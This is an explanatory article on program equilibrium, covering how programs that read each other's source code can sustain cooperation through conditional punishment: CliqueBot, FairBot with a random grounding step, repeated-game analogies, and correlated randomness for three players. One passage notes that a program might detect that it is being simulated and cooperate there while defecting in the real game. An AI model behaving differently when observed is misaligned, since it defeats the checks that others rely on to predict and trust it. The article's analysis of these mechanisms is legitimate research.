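# Randomized punishment in program equilibrium between agents that can read each other's source code

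## What is a program game, and how can code punish?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. The program reads the other players' programs and then acts for its owner. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, mainly because they allow cooperation where ordinary game theory predicts none. This cooperation depends on conditional commitments. The code fixes in advance how its owner will treat each possible opponent, including which ones it will punish. A shop makes this kind of commitment when it advertises that it will match any competitor's price. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) lists smart contracts, transparent institutions and AI agents with readable source code among the things that program games could model.

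Every program game starts from a base game, the ordinary game whose actions the programs choose. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that the researcher Caspar Oesterheld describes in a podcast interview with Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, each of two players either adds 1 to their own payoff (defects) or adds 3 to the other player's (cooperates). The payoffs, with the row player's first, are:

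| | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets exactly 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. So both defect and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

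In a program game, the players simultaneously submit programs p₁ and p₂. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action, or a probability for each action. Player 1 plays p₁(p₂), player 2 plays p₂(p₁), and each receives the base game's payoff for that pair. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different program. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term.

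Readable code adds new equilibria, but mutual defection remains one. If one player submits DefectBot, a program that always defects, the other can do no better than submit DefectBot too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that any equilibrium of the base game in which players don't randomize is also an equilibrium of the program game, with each player submitting a program that always plays their action from the base game equilibrium.

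### CliqueBot

The simplest program that produces a new equilibrium is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

If both players submit CliqueBot, each copy finds that the two texts match and cooperates, so each player gets 3. If one player submits any other program, the opposing CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects. The new program can then get 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, so the player who switched gets at most 1 instead of 3. The same holds for the other player, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium.

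The argument holds whatever the other program contains. No program can get the tempting payoff of 4 against CliqueBot, because CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and an exact copy cooperates back.

A program that compares its opponent with itself needs its own text. Many models give it that text, but programmers can also write code that reproduces its own source. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, printed a 37-line BASIC program that reads another program and reports whether the two are the same. He then imagined a tournament between five self-recognizing programs and five that always defect, with slightly different payoffs (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection). Each program plays every other once, so the defectors finish with 9 points each and the self-recognizers with 13.

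As Howard's paper went to press, he learned that R. Preston McAfee had already reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022), Ariel Rubinstein presented the program again in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, and Tennenholtz did so in 2004. Both also went beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma and gave a general theorem about what programs can sustain.

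### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

How much programs can sustain depends on how hard the players can punish one another. The relevant quantity is the minimax payoff, the most a player can secure when all the others act to hold that player down. For player i it is

$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i}),$$

where $u_i$ is player i's payoff, $s_i$ is player i's strategy and $s_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 1: the worst the opponent can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect as well.

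Keeping a player's payoff low sometimes requires randomness. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a trend-setter who wants to punish a copier. The copier gets 3 for matching the trend-setter's style and 1 for missing it. If the trend-setter picks one style with certainty, the copier matches it and gets 3. If the trend-setter picks between the two styles with a fair coin toss, the copier gets 2 on average.

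Tennenholtz's theorem is that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and gives every player at least their minimax payoff. Feasible means that the players could produce the payoffs by independently choosing strategies, which may be randomized. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games that was common knowledge in the field before anyone published it.

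The proof constructs a single program for everyone to submit. The program stores each player's agreed strategy and, for each player i, the strategies with which the others can hold i to $v_i$. It compares the other players' programs with its own text. If they all match, it plays its owner's agreed strategy. If player i's program differs, it plays its owner's part in punishing i. A player i who deviates alone therefore gets at most $v_i$, which is no more than i would get under the agreement. CliqueBot is the special case in which the agreement is to cooperate and the punishment is to defect.

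The proof relies entirely on punishment, so the agreed outcome need not be fair or efficient. It only has to be no worse for anyone than the punishment. Oesterheld's example in the interview is an agreement under which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the first player then averages 1.8 and the second 3.4. The first player would like to cooperate less, but any edit to its program brings permanent defection and a payoff of at most 1. The agreement would still be an equilibrium if the second player cooperated only one time in three, which would leave the first player with 1. The theorem excludes an outcome of 4 for one player and 0 for the other, because the player with 0 could submit DefectBot and be sure of at least 1.

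In some games punishing also hurts the punisher, so a person who had threatened it might back down when the time came. In the model, the submitted code carries out the punishment, so players have no later chance to back down.

None of this requires software. Kalai and colleagues replace programs with "commitment devices", which can be anything that selects a player's strategy in response to the opponent's device. In one of their examples, each side in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive otherwise. If both sides hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching.

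Kalai and colleagues' folk theorem covers two-player games and reaches payoffs that Tennenholtz's does not, because it lets the players coordinate their randomness. In one game, for example, each player either fights or relinquishes. A lone fighter gets 10 and the other player 0, two fighters get 2 each, and two players who relinquish get nothing. If both fight with the same probability, independently, the most each can average is 3.125. If a fair joint lottery picks one of them to fight, each averages 5. Kalai and colleagues build the lottery into the choice of devices. Each player picks a device at random, and the two picks together determine the outcome so that neither player can bias it alone.

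### One extra space

CliqueBot defects even when the other program's text differs only trivially from its own. If two people who intend to cooperate both write CliqueBot, but one types an extra space, both programs defect and each player gets 1 instead of 3. Oesterheld points out in the interview that two programs would also punish each other if one were written as "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other as "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate", although the rule is the same. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot a "poor citizen" for this reason.

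Two CliqueBots form a Nash equilibrium despite this weakness, because neither player can gain by changing programs while the other's stays fixed. But the players must first choose the same text, character for character. If they can talk beforehand, one can send the other a file. Otherwise they seem very unlikely to match, especially if the program is longer than one line. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes the equilibrium as "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice". Later work by Oesterheld and others looks for more robust programs, though he concedes to Filan that "robust" remains an intuitive notion here, with no agreed formal definition.

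Howard suggested loosening the identity check to compare only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the programs could differ everywhere else. That helps a little, but an extra space inside the subroutine still makes the check fail. Looser checks can be exploited. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament, from around 2014, in which many entrants looked for particular words in the opponent's code. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

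Howard had seen the general problem in what biologists call the green-beard effect. A gene might give its carriers a visible label (the green beard) and also make them generous to anyone else with that label. Mutants that have the beard but not the generosity can then exploit the rest. CliqueBot is immune because its label is its entire text, which no program can display without also behaving like CliqueBot. For the same reason, it rejects a copy of itself that has even one extra space.

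### Run the opponent and copy it

A program that responded only to the opponent's behaviour would avoid both problems. The natural candidate runs the opponent's program, with itself as the input, and does whatever the opponent does, so spacing and wording no longer matter. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot. An opponent whose program halts gets 3 by cooperating with this program and 1 by defecting, so the best reply is to cooperate.

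If both players submit this program, neither copy ever picks an action. To choose one, copy A runs copy B with A as input. B's first step is to run A with B as input. That simulated A starts by running B again, and so on without end, so every level of the simulation waits for the one below it. Howard described this regress in 1988 and, because of it, required every program in his imagined tournament to answer within a set time or number of steps.

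More computing power would not help, because the two commitments do not determine an outcome. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma who each commit to match the other's action. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with these commitments. If one player commits to match and the other to mismatch, no outcome is consistent with both commitments. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring each device to respond to the opponent's device and never to the action that device takes.

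Other authors change the rules so that every program produces a result. Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops, which can still compare texts and always finish. Oesterheld (2022) permits a convention under which a program that never halts counts as defecting. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allows any program but reduces a player's payoff with every step of computation, to zero if the program runs forever. Two copies of the copying program would still get only 1 each under Oesterheld's convention and 0 each under Fortnow's rule.

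Putting a time limit inside the program doesn't solve the problem either. Howard considered programs that simulate the opponent for N steps, copy its action if it has finished by then, and defect if it hasn't. Suppose such a program plays against its own copy and the simulation finishes within the limit. If the program takes T steps in total, simulating the copy takes at least T steps and acting on the result takes a few more, so the total exceeds T, a contradiction. The limit must therefore cut the simulation off, and both programs defect. A program with a large enough N can still predict one with a smaller N.

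Two kinds of program avoid this problem. Proof-based programs search for a formal proof about the opponent's behaviour instead of running its code. Programs of the second kind still simulate the opponent, but they add randomness. The ε-grounded FairBot in Oesterheld's 2018 paper cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its action, so eventually some level of the simulation acts without starting another.

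Programs of this second kind use randomness to end the regress and to set how likely punishment is. The first depends on the grounding probability ε, which is the chance that a program acts without simulating anyone. The second depends on the retaliation probability ρ, which is the chance that a program punishes after seeing a defection in simulation.

Punishment can deter defection even when it is uncertain. Suppose a program always detects a defector, defects in return with probability ρ and otherwise cooperates. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the defector then averages 4 − 3ρ, which is no better than the 3 available from cooperating once ρ reaches 1/3. A program might keep ρ below 1 because it can misread an opponent that was keeping to the agreement, and a lower ρ means it punishes such opponents less often. The values of ρ and ε can be set independently. The ε-grounded FairBot copies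 every defection it sees, so its ρ is 1 whatever its ε. A variant of CliqueBot could punish programs that differ from it with probability 1/2, and it would need no ε because it never simulates its opponent.

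## How does a small random chance stop programs from simulating each other forever?

The ε-grounded FairBot is the copying program with a random first step. Oesterheld's 2022 note gives pseudocode that amounts to this:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    return opponent(FairBot)
```

The last line runs the opponent's program with FairBot's own source code as the input, and returns whatever action results.

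A program given the same input does the same thing every time, so Oesterheld treats the chance as an extra input, an endless string of random bits. If ε is 1/8, for example, the program cooperates without simulating its opponent when the first three bits are all 0.

### Two copies

Suppose ε is 0.1 and both players submit this program. Player 1's copy is A and player 2's is B. Each time either copy runs, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates immediately if the number is below 0.1.

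Suppose A draws 0.62, so it runs B with A as the input. The simulated B draws 0.35, so it runs A. This second A draws 0.04 and returns Cooperate. The simulated B copies that output, the original A copies the simulated B, and player 1 cooperates. Player 2's actual program runs a separate chain of simulations with its own draws, and that chain will probably have a different length.

Each call ends the chain with probability ε, so the chance that the chain is still going after n calls is (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.1, this is 35% after 10 calls, 0.5% after 50 and 0.003% after 100. The chain goes on forever only if every draw is above ε, which has probability zero, so the programs halt with probability 1. The average chain has 1/ε calls, counting the first, or 10 when ε = 0.1.

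Both players cooperate, however long the chains are. Cooperate is the only action in the program's text, so the last level of a chain must cooperate, and every level above it copies that action.

A little algebra gives the same answer and shows what else ε does. Let x be the probability that A cooperates and y the probability that B does. Then

$$x = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,y, \qquad y = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,x.$$

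If ε is 0, both equations reduce to x = y, which mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy. Kalai and colleagues pointed out the same ambiguity when two players commit to match each other. With any positive ε, the only solution is x = y = 1. The random step therefore ends the regress and also makes mutual cooperation the only consistent outcome.

The players can choose different values of ε. Oesterheld's result holds even if one value is 0, which reduces that player's program to plain copying. The chain can then end only on the other program's turns, so it takes about twice as many calls to end.

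### Why defecting doesn't pay

Suppose player 2 replaces FairBot with another program, which defects against player 1's FairBot with probability q. Player 2's program receives FairBot's source code as input in both the simulation and the actual game, so q is the same in both. FairBot defects only if it gets past its first step (probability 1 − ε) and the simulated program then defects (probability q), so it defects with probability (1 − ε)q.

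In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, each defection adds 1 to the opponent's own payoff, and each defection by FairBot costs the opponent 3. Compared with always cooperating, the opponent gains q and loses 3(1 − ε)q, so its average payoff is

$$3 + q - 3(1-\varepsilon)\,q.$$

A program gains nothing by deviating as long as 3(1 − ε) is at least 1, so ε can be as high as 2/3. At ε = 0.1, a program that always defects gets 1.3 and one that defects half the time gets 2.15, while one that cooperates gets 3. At ε = 2/3, the opponent gets 3 whatever it does. At ε = 0.8, a program that always defects gets 3.4, more than the 3 from cooperating, so the equilibrium no longer holds.

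The limit depends on how much cooperating adds to the other player's payoff. If it added b instead of 3, the limit would be 1 − 1/b, which is 1/2 when b = 2.

The action FairBot observes in simulation is drawn separately from the one the opponent takes in the game. If the opponent defects half the time, FairBot will sometimes cooperate when the opponent defects and defect when the opponent cooperates. Even with these mismatches, FairBot's punishments lower the opponent's average payoff, which is enough to deter defection.

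The argument requires the opponent to behave the same way in simulation as in the game. In the formal model it must, because its input is the same in both cases. On a real computer, it might be able to detect that it is being simulated, for instance by counting the unfinished function calls in memory. It could then cooperate in simulation and defect in the actual game.

### Punishing only some defections

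A more lenient version of FairBot could retaliate against a defection it observes with a probability ρ below 1. Two such programs still always cooperate with each other, because neither program's chain of simulations ever produces a defection to punish.

How lenient can the program be? The answer is a new calculation, which extends Oesterheld's condition by one step. The opponent now meets defection with probability (1 − ε)ρq, so it gains q and loses 3(1 − ε)ρq. Deviating doesn't pay if

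$$\rho \ge \frac{1}{3(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

At ε = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.37. It approaches 1/3 as ε shrinks, which is its value for a program that always detects a defector. At ε = 2/3 the program has to punish every defection it observes.

Setting ρ at the threshold deters a player who cares only about their own payoff, but it gives little protection against one who defects anyway. At ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.37, DefectBot gets 3 and the lenient program gets about 0.33. With ρ = 1, DefectBot gets 1.3 and FairBot gets 0.9. So a player who expects some opponents to defect regardless has a reason to set ρ well above the threshold, despite the risk of punishing by mistake.

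### Strategies from repeated games

FairBot's opening move is to cooperate, and its response to a simulated action is to copy it. Oesterheld's 2018 paper generalizes the program to other two-player games by leaving both choices open. The result is the ε-grounded π-bot, where π (the policy) is any rule for turning the opponent's simulated action into an action of one's own:

```
πBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
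        return the opening move
    a = opponent(πBot)
    return π(a)
```

An opening move and a response to the opponent's last move also define a simple strategy for a repeated game, in which the same two players play the base game round after round. The best-known example is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. FairBot is the program version of tit for tat, and the lenient version corresponds to a tit for tat that leaves some defections unpunished.

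When two π-bots meet, the innermost simulation acts as round 1 of a repeated game, because it has nothing to react to. The program that ran it plays round 2, and so on outwards to the actual program, which plays the last round. Cooper and colleagues call a program's position in this sequence its time step. The actual program is on time step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. A repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round has the same distribution of lengths.

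The payoffs match too. A repeated game with ε = 0.1 lasts 10 rounds on average. Against tit for tat, a player who always defects gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 13, or 1.3 per round. DefectBot also gets 1.3 against FairBot.

Because of this match, the programs inherit properties of the strategies behind them. One is exploitability, or how much more the opponent can get than the player using the strategy. Against a constant defector, tit for tat can lose only the first round, by 4 points, which is 0.4 per round over 10 rounds. This equals the gap between DefectBot's 1.3 and FairBot's 0.9. Oesterheld proves that this inheritance holds in general. It holds because any program facing a given π-bot has a fixed probability of taking each action, which makes it equivalent to a repeated-game opponent that ignores the past and uses the same probabilities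 every round. A program therefore can't do anything to a π-bot that a repeated-game opponent couldn't do to the π-bot's strategy.

So program designers can borrow from a large literature, at least for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where researchers have held many tournaments between repeated-game strategies. Oesterheld suggests to Filan that in games with several degrees of cooperation, a strategy could be slightly more cooperative than the opponent was last time, in the hope of leading both players to a better outcome. Suppose there are ten levels, the opening move is level 5, and π goes one level above the level it observes. Two such programs reach level 10 if the chain has at least six time steps, which happens with probability 59% at ε = 0.1 and 95% at ε = 0.01.

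Like tit for tat, FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, although it could get 4 by defecting. Oesterheld isn't sure how bad this apparent flaw is, because a strategic opponent might submit CooperateBot on purpose. He describes a player who picks at random from a list of programs. The first is CooperateBot. The second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that meets CooperateBot can't safely defect against this player, because the second program may be simulating the meeting. Programs in a one-shot game have far less opportunity to test an opponent than players in a repeated game, who could defect once in, say, round 20 and see whether the opponent reacts.

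### Strategies that need two simulations

Some well-known strategies can't become ε-grounded π-bots of this kind, because they depend on more than the opponent's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever. If the opponent defected three rounds ago and has cooperated since, grim trigger still defects, but a π-bot would observe only the latest cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own previous move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected, so a program following it would also need its own previous move as input.

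The obvious remedy is to run a second simulation, of the program itself or of the opponent at an earlier round. But then the calls multiply. If each call starts two new ones with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2(1 − ε) on average, which is more than 1 whenever ε is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues call the result a "hydra of simulations" and show that it may never end. Their argument fits in one equation. Let h be the probability that a call eventually halts. Either the call acts at once, or both of its simulations have to halt, so

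$$h = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,h^2.$$

This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below 1/2, the smaller one is the probability that the program halts. At ε = 0.1, the program halts only one time in nine.

Raising ε above 1/2 would keep the number of calls finite, but more than half the time the program would then act without simulating its opponent. The same problem arises in games with three or more players, where a program has several opponents to simulate.

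### The cost of a small ε

Even with a single simulation per call, ε involves a trade-off. A small ε makes the chains long, while a large one gives more free cooperation to defectors and leaves less room for leniency. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the figures are:

| ε | Average number of calls | DefectBot's payoff against FairBot | Lowest ρ that deters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.03 | 0.34 |
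| 0.1 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |

The extra calls don't change the outcome for two FairBots, which cooperate however deep the chain goes. In the interview, Filan finds these calls wasteful, and Oesterheld largely agrees.

Long chains of simulations can also prevent cooperation. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second and copies the result, or defects if the run hasn't finished. BudgetBot can cooperate with FairBot, but if ε is small enough, it reaches the time limit before getting a result and defects. FairBot, which runs BudgetBot in turn, may then copy the defection. Time limits like this are common in practice. For example, a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code gave each program 10 seconds per game.

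Oesterheld suggests to Filan a shortcut that skips the nested calls and samples their depth directly. A program that recognizes its opponent as another π-bot can draw the length of the chain from the distribution above, take the opening move of whichever program would have ended the chain, and apply the two policies in alternation until it gets back to the top. If both are FairBots, the program doesn't need to draw a length, because the opening move is Cooperate and every later step copies it, so the result is always Cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a compiler (software that translates code into machine instructions) making this simplification automatically, as compilers already do with other predictable code. The compiler would need to recognize only a few patterns and could run any other opponent in the ordinary way.

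*A failed solution to open-source game theory* also tries a more radical way to reduce the number of calls, testing the opponent against a stand-in. The program runs the opponent with CooperateBot as the input and cooperates if the opponent does. Against FairBot, this takes only two calls. But the opponent can read the code of whatever program it faces, so it can cooperate with programs that ignore their opponents, as CooperateBot does, and defect against all others. It then passes the test and defects in the actual game. The post concludes that an opponent can always tell a naive stand-in from the real thing. FairBot avoids this problem by giving the simulated opponent FairBot's own source code, which is also why the simulations nest.

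### Forum comments and NicerBot

The idea circulated in online forums before Oesterheld published it. In the discussion before the 2013 tournament, one participant proposed the same program under the name MimicBot and worked out that the average depth of simulation is 1/ε and that cooperating is the best reply when ε is below 1/2. In another thread, a commenter suggested cooperating 1% of the time and otherwise running the other program. The simulation would then take 100 iterations on average.

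Jessica Taylor later proposed a version called NicerBot in a forum comment, which Oesterheld cites in the 2018 paper. Instead of running its opponent, NicerBot uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015). The oracle takes a program and a number p, and answers whether the program's probability of giving a certain output is greater than p. The program may consult the same oracle, which would normally allow paradoxes, such as a program that uses the oracle to predict its own output and then does the opposite. The oracle avoids them by answering at random when the probability is exactly p.

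With probability ε, NicerBot cooperates. Otherwise it uses the oracle to cooperate with the same probability as its opponent. To do this, it can draw p at random between 0 and 1, use one query to check whether the opponent's probability of cooperating is greater than p, and cooperate if it is.

With a reflective oracle, there is no chain of simulations to end, but ε is still necessary to guarantee mutual cooperation. Filan remarks in the interview that plain copying might work, depending on the oracle. If two programs just match each other, any equal pair of probabilities is consistent, so the oracle's answers could lead to mutual defection. With a positive ε, mutual cooperation is the only solution to the equations for x and y.

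*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, another forum post, objects that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. This is true of the version the post describes, which cooperates with a probability ε higher than its opponent's. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent can defect with probability ε, still be certain of cooperation, and get 3 + ε instead of 3. The objection doesn't apply to Taylor's version, which cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x against an opponent that cooperates with probability x. This is below 1 whenever x is, so any chance of defection by the opponent makes Taylor's version less likely to cooperate. The post's other objections apply to both versions. It is not obvious how to extend NicerBot to exploit CooperateBot, and NicerBot doesn't follow from any general theory of decision-making.

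The post's alternative gives each player a prediction written as a string of letters, C for cooperate and D for defect. The first letter predicts the opponent's action, the second gives the opponent's prediction of the player's own action, and so on, possibly without end. ProbabilisticFairBot outputs the first letter, or C if the string is empty. To find the result of a game, one imagines the two players moving in turn forever, with an empty prediction for whoever goes first, and takes the long-run frequencies. The opening move starts the sequence but happens only once, so in effect ε has shrunk to zero. Two ProbabilisticFairBots cooperate with certainty, and a ProbabilisticFairBot never cooperates more often than its opponent, so DefectBot cannot exploit it.

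A commenter replied that real agents would not be given such predictions and would have to make their own, and that no algorithm can determine the outcome for every pair of strategies the scheme allows.

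## What can programs sustain when they share a source of randomness?

The programs in the previous section each faced one opponent. With three players, each program has two, and the obvious extension of the ε-grounded π-bot simulates both with probability 1 − ε. At ε = 0.1, this produces an average of 1.8 simulations at the first level, 3.24 at the second and about 357 at the tenth. The process halts with probability 1/9, as it does for a program that simulates both its opponent and itself.

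Cooper and colleagues prove that if each call starts more than one simulation on average, the process has some chance of never halting, however the program picks the number of simulations. Programs that draw their random numbers independently must therefore start at most one simulation per call on average to be sure of halting.

### Simulating one opponent at random

A program can stay within this limit by choosing one opponent at random and simulating only that one. This is enough in some games, such as Cooper and colleagues' three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff, including their own, and a defector adds 2 to only their own. Each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates a random opponent and copies its action.

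Suppose player 1 always defects. Player 2's program simulates player 1 half the time and player 3 the other half, and player 3's program does the equivalent. If each of them defects with probability p, then

$$p = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

At ε = 0.1, p is 0.82. Player 1 gains 1 by defecting but loses 1 for each opponent who defects in return, for an average loss of 1.64. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for any ε up to 1/3. The programs never identify who defected first, but that information wouldn't help because their only punishment hurts everyone.

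### The problem of blame

Cooper and colleagues then describe a game in which the punisher has to know whom to blame. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can cooperate, which has no effect, or punish one of the others by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other. The outcomes that matter here are:

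| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs to 1, 2, 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | 6, 6, 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 11, 3 |
| Punishes 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 8, 6 |
| Punishes 2 | Defects | Defects | 0, 5, 11 |
| Punishes 3 | Defects | Defects | 0, 11, 5 |

If player 2 defects and only player 1 punishes, player 2 still gets 8, more than the 6 from cooperating. Player 3 has to defect too, which lowers player 2's payoff to 5.

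But if player 1's program simulates only player 3 and observes a defection, player 1 cannot tell whether player 3 defected first or is punishing player 2. If player 1 punishes player 3 by mistake, player 2 gets 11, as much as if nobody had punished.

Suppose ε is tiny and players 2 and 3 copy each other. Player 1's program simulates each opponent half the time and punishes any defector it finds. If player 2 always defects, player 3 almost always does too, so player 1 punishes each of them about equally often and the transfers cancel out. Player 2 gains 5 from defecting and loses only 3 from player 3's defection. Player 1 can't deter both players by changing how often it simulates each one, because deterring player 2 requires simulating player 2 at least 67 percentage points more often than player 3, and deterring player 3 requires the opposite.

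### The correlated ε-grounded π-bot

Cooper and colleagues' solution is to give all the programs the same random numbers. Each program receives the other programs' code, an endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 that all the programs share, and another sequence that only it receives. Nothing inside a program is random, so a program that simulates another can choose which random numbers to feed it. The correlated ε-grounded π-bot makes use of this:

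```
CorrelatedPiBot(opponents, shared, private):
    T = how many shared numbers come before the first one below ε
    for t = 1 to T:
        for each player j, including this one:
            run j's program with the first (T + 1 − t)
                shared numbers removed
            record the result as j's action in round t
    return π(all recorded actions)
```

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the shared sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so T is 3 and the actual programs are on time step 4.

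To simulate round 1, the program removes the first three numbers and runs everyone's program on the sequence that starts with 0.04. T is 0 for these simulated programs, so they act immediately. For round 2, it removes two numbers, and the simulated programs start from 0.81. They are on time step 2, so they simulate round 1 themselves before acting. For round 3, it removes only the first number, 0.62. The last line then applies the policy π to the three-round history of everyone's actions. When T is 0, the history is empty and π gives the opening move.

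The actual programs all read the same numbers, so they are on the same time step and reconstruct the same history. Cutting off a few numbers leaves a sequence that looks like any other random sequence, so a program cannot determine from its input whether it is in a simulation. Similarly, players in a repeated game with a random end never know which round is the last.

A full history solves the problem of blame. In Cooper and colleagues' policies for this game, player 1 punishes whoever defected first, and players 2 and 3 defect once anyone has defected. Suppose player 2's program cooperates on time step 1 and defects on every later one. With the sequence above, everyone cooperates on time step 1 and player 2 defects on time step 2. On time step 3, player 1 punishes player 2 and player 3 defects. On time step 4, player 1's program finds that player 2 defected before player 3, so it punishes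 player 2 again.

If player 2's program always defects, it gets 11 on time step 1, when there is no history to react to, and 5 on any later step. Its average is 5 + 6ε, or 5.6 at ε = 0.1, so player 2 gains nothing by defecting as long as ε is at most 1/6.

### Halting and running time

Each simulation starts further along the shared sequence than the call that started it, so simulations can't nest more than T levels deep. Since T is finite with probability 1, the programs halt with probability 1. This holds even if each program uses its own value of ε, in which case the smallest value determines the maximum depth. An equilibrium also has to hold up when one player submits a different program. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs still halt if, for instance, that program simulates only the other players, removes at most some fixed number of shared numbers each time and makes finitely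 many calls of its own.

The programs are certain to halt, but Cooper and colleagues prove that their expected running time is infinite whenever at least two of them have an ε below 1/2. Each call simulates every player at every earlier time step, and each of those simulations does the same, so with n players a program makes (n + 1)ᵀ − 1 calls in total. For three players, this is 63 calls at T = 3 and 262,143 at T = 9, the average T when ε = 0.1. At that ε, each value of T is only 10% less likely than the one before but requires about four times as many calls, so the expected number of calls is infinite.

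Almost all of these calls are duplicates. Each time step has only n distinct calls, one for each player's program, because everything else in the input is the same. A program can therefore save the result of each call and reuse it (memoization), which leaves nT calls, or 27 on average for three players at ε = 0.1. The expected running time is then finite and grows as a polynomial in 1/ε, provided the policy itself doesn't take too long to process a history.

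### Any strategy for a repeated game

The earlier π-bots could only follow policies that respond to the opponent's last move. The correlated version can follow any policy for a repeated game, including grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if all the programs, or all but one, are correlated π-bots with the same ε, each player's expected payoff is exactly ε times their expected total in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. The factor of ε appears because players receive only one payoff in the program game but one per round in the repeated game, which lasts 1/ε rounds on average. If one program isn't a correlated π-bot, it can be any program that halts, and what it does on each time step defines a strategy for the repeated game.

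A folk theorem follows. If ε is small enough, correlated π-bots can sustain in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than their minimax payoff. Feasible payoffs here include those that players can reach only by coordinating their choices, which Tennenholtz's theorem excludes.

The proof uses a fixed list of actions, one for each player on each time step. The programs follow the list until a player departs from it, and the others then hold that player to the minimax payoff from then on. Such a list could replace the lottery in Kalai and colleagues' game of fighting or relinquishing, where a lone fighter gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. Player 1 fights on odd time steps and player 2 on even ones. The two programs are always on the same step, so exactly one of them fights. At ε = 0.1, the step is odd with probability 0.526, which gives player 1 an average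 of 5.26 and player 2 an average of 4.74. A less regular list can give each player an average of exactly 5. A player who fights out of turn gets 2 and can't get more than 2 on any later step.

Because all the programs have the same history, several players can also punish at the same time. Some games require this, such as Cooper and colleagues' game of three pirates dividing their gold, in which a single punisher achieves nothing.

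### Why programs punish private randomness

The theorem assumes that programs use the shared numbers, not private ones, for any random choice the agreement calls for. Suppose player 2's program uses a private number to decide whether to defect. The other players don't have that number. If each substituted one of their own, player 1 might observe a defection where player 3 observes cooperation, and they would disagree on whether there was anything to punish.

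Correlated π-bots therefore check whether each simulated program reads a private number. If it does, the simulation returns a marker instead of an action. All the players then record the same marker, and their policies can treat it as a deviation and punish it. A program that reads a private number and then ignores it also gets the marker, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether its output depends on a given input.

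Punishers may also need private randomness. For example, a trend-setter who punishes a copier with a coin toss has to hide the result from the copier. The punisher's actions then also appear in the history as markers, so the policy has to distinguish the player who randomized first from those who randomized in response. It can do this from the order of the rounds, as in the blame game. If punishment is endless, the policy also doesn't need to work out which actions the markers hide. Cooper and colleagues suggest the milder alternative of punishing until the deviator is worse off even on the most pessimistic assumptions about the hidden actions.

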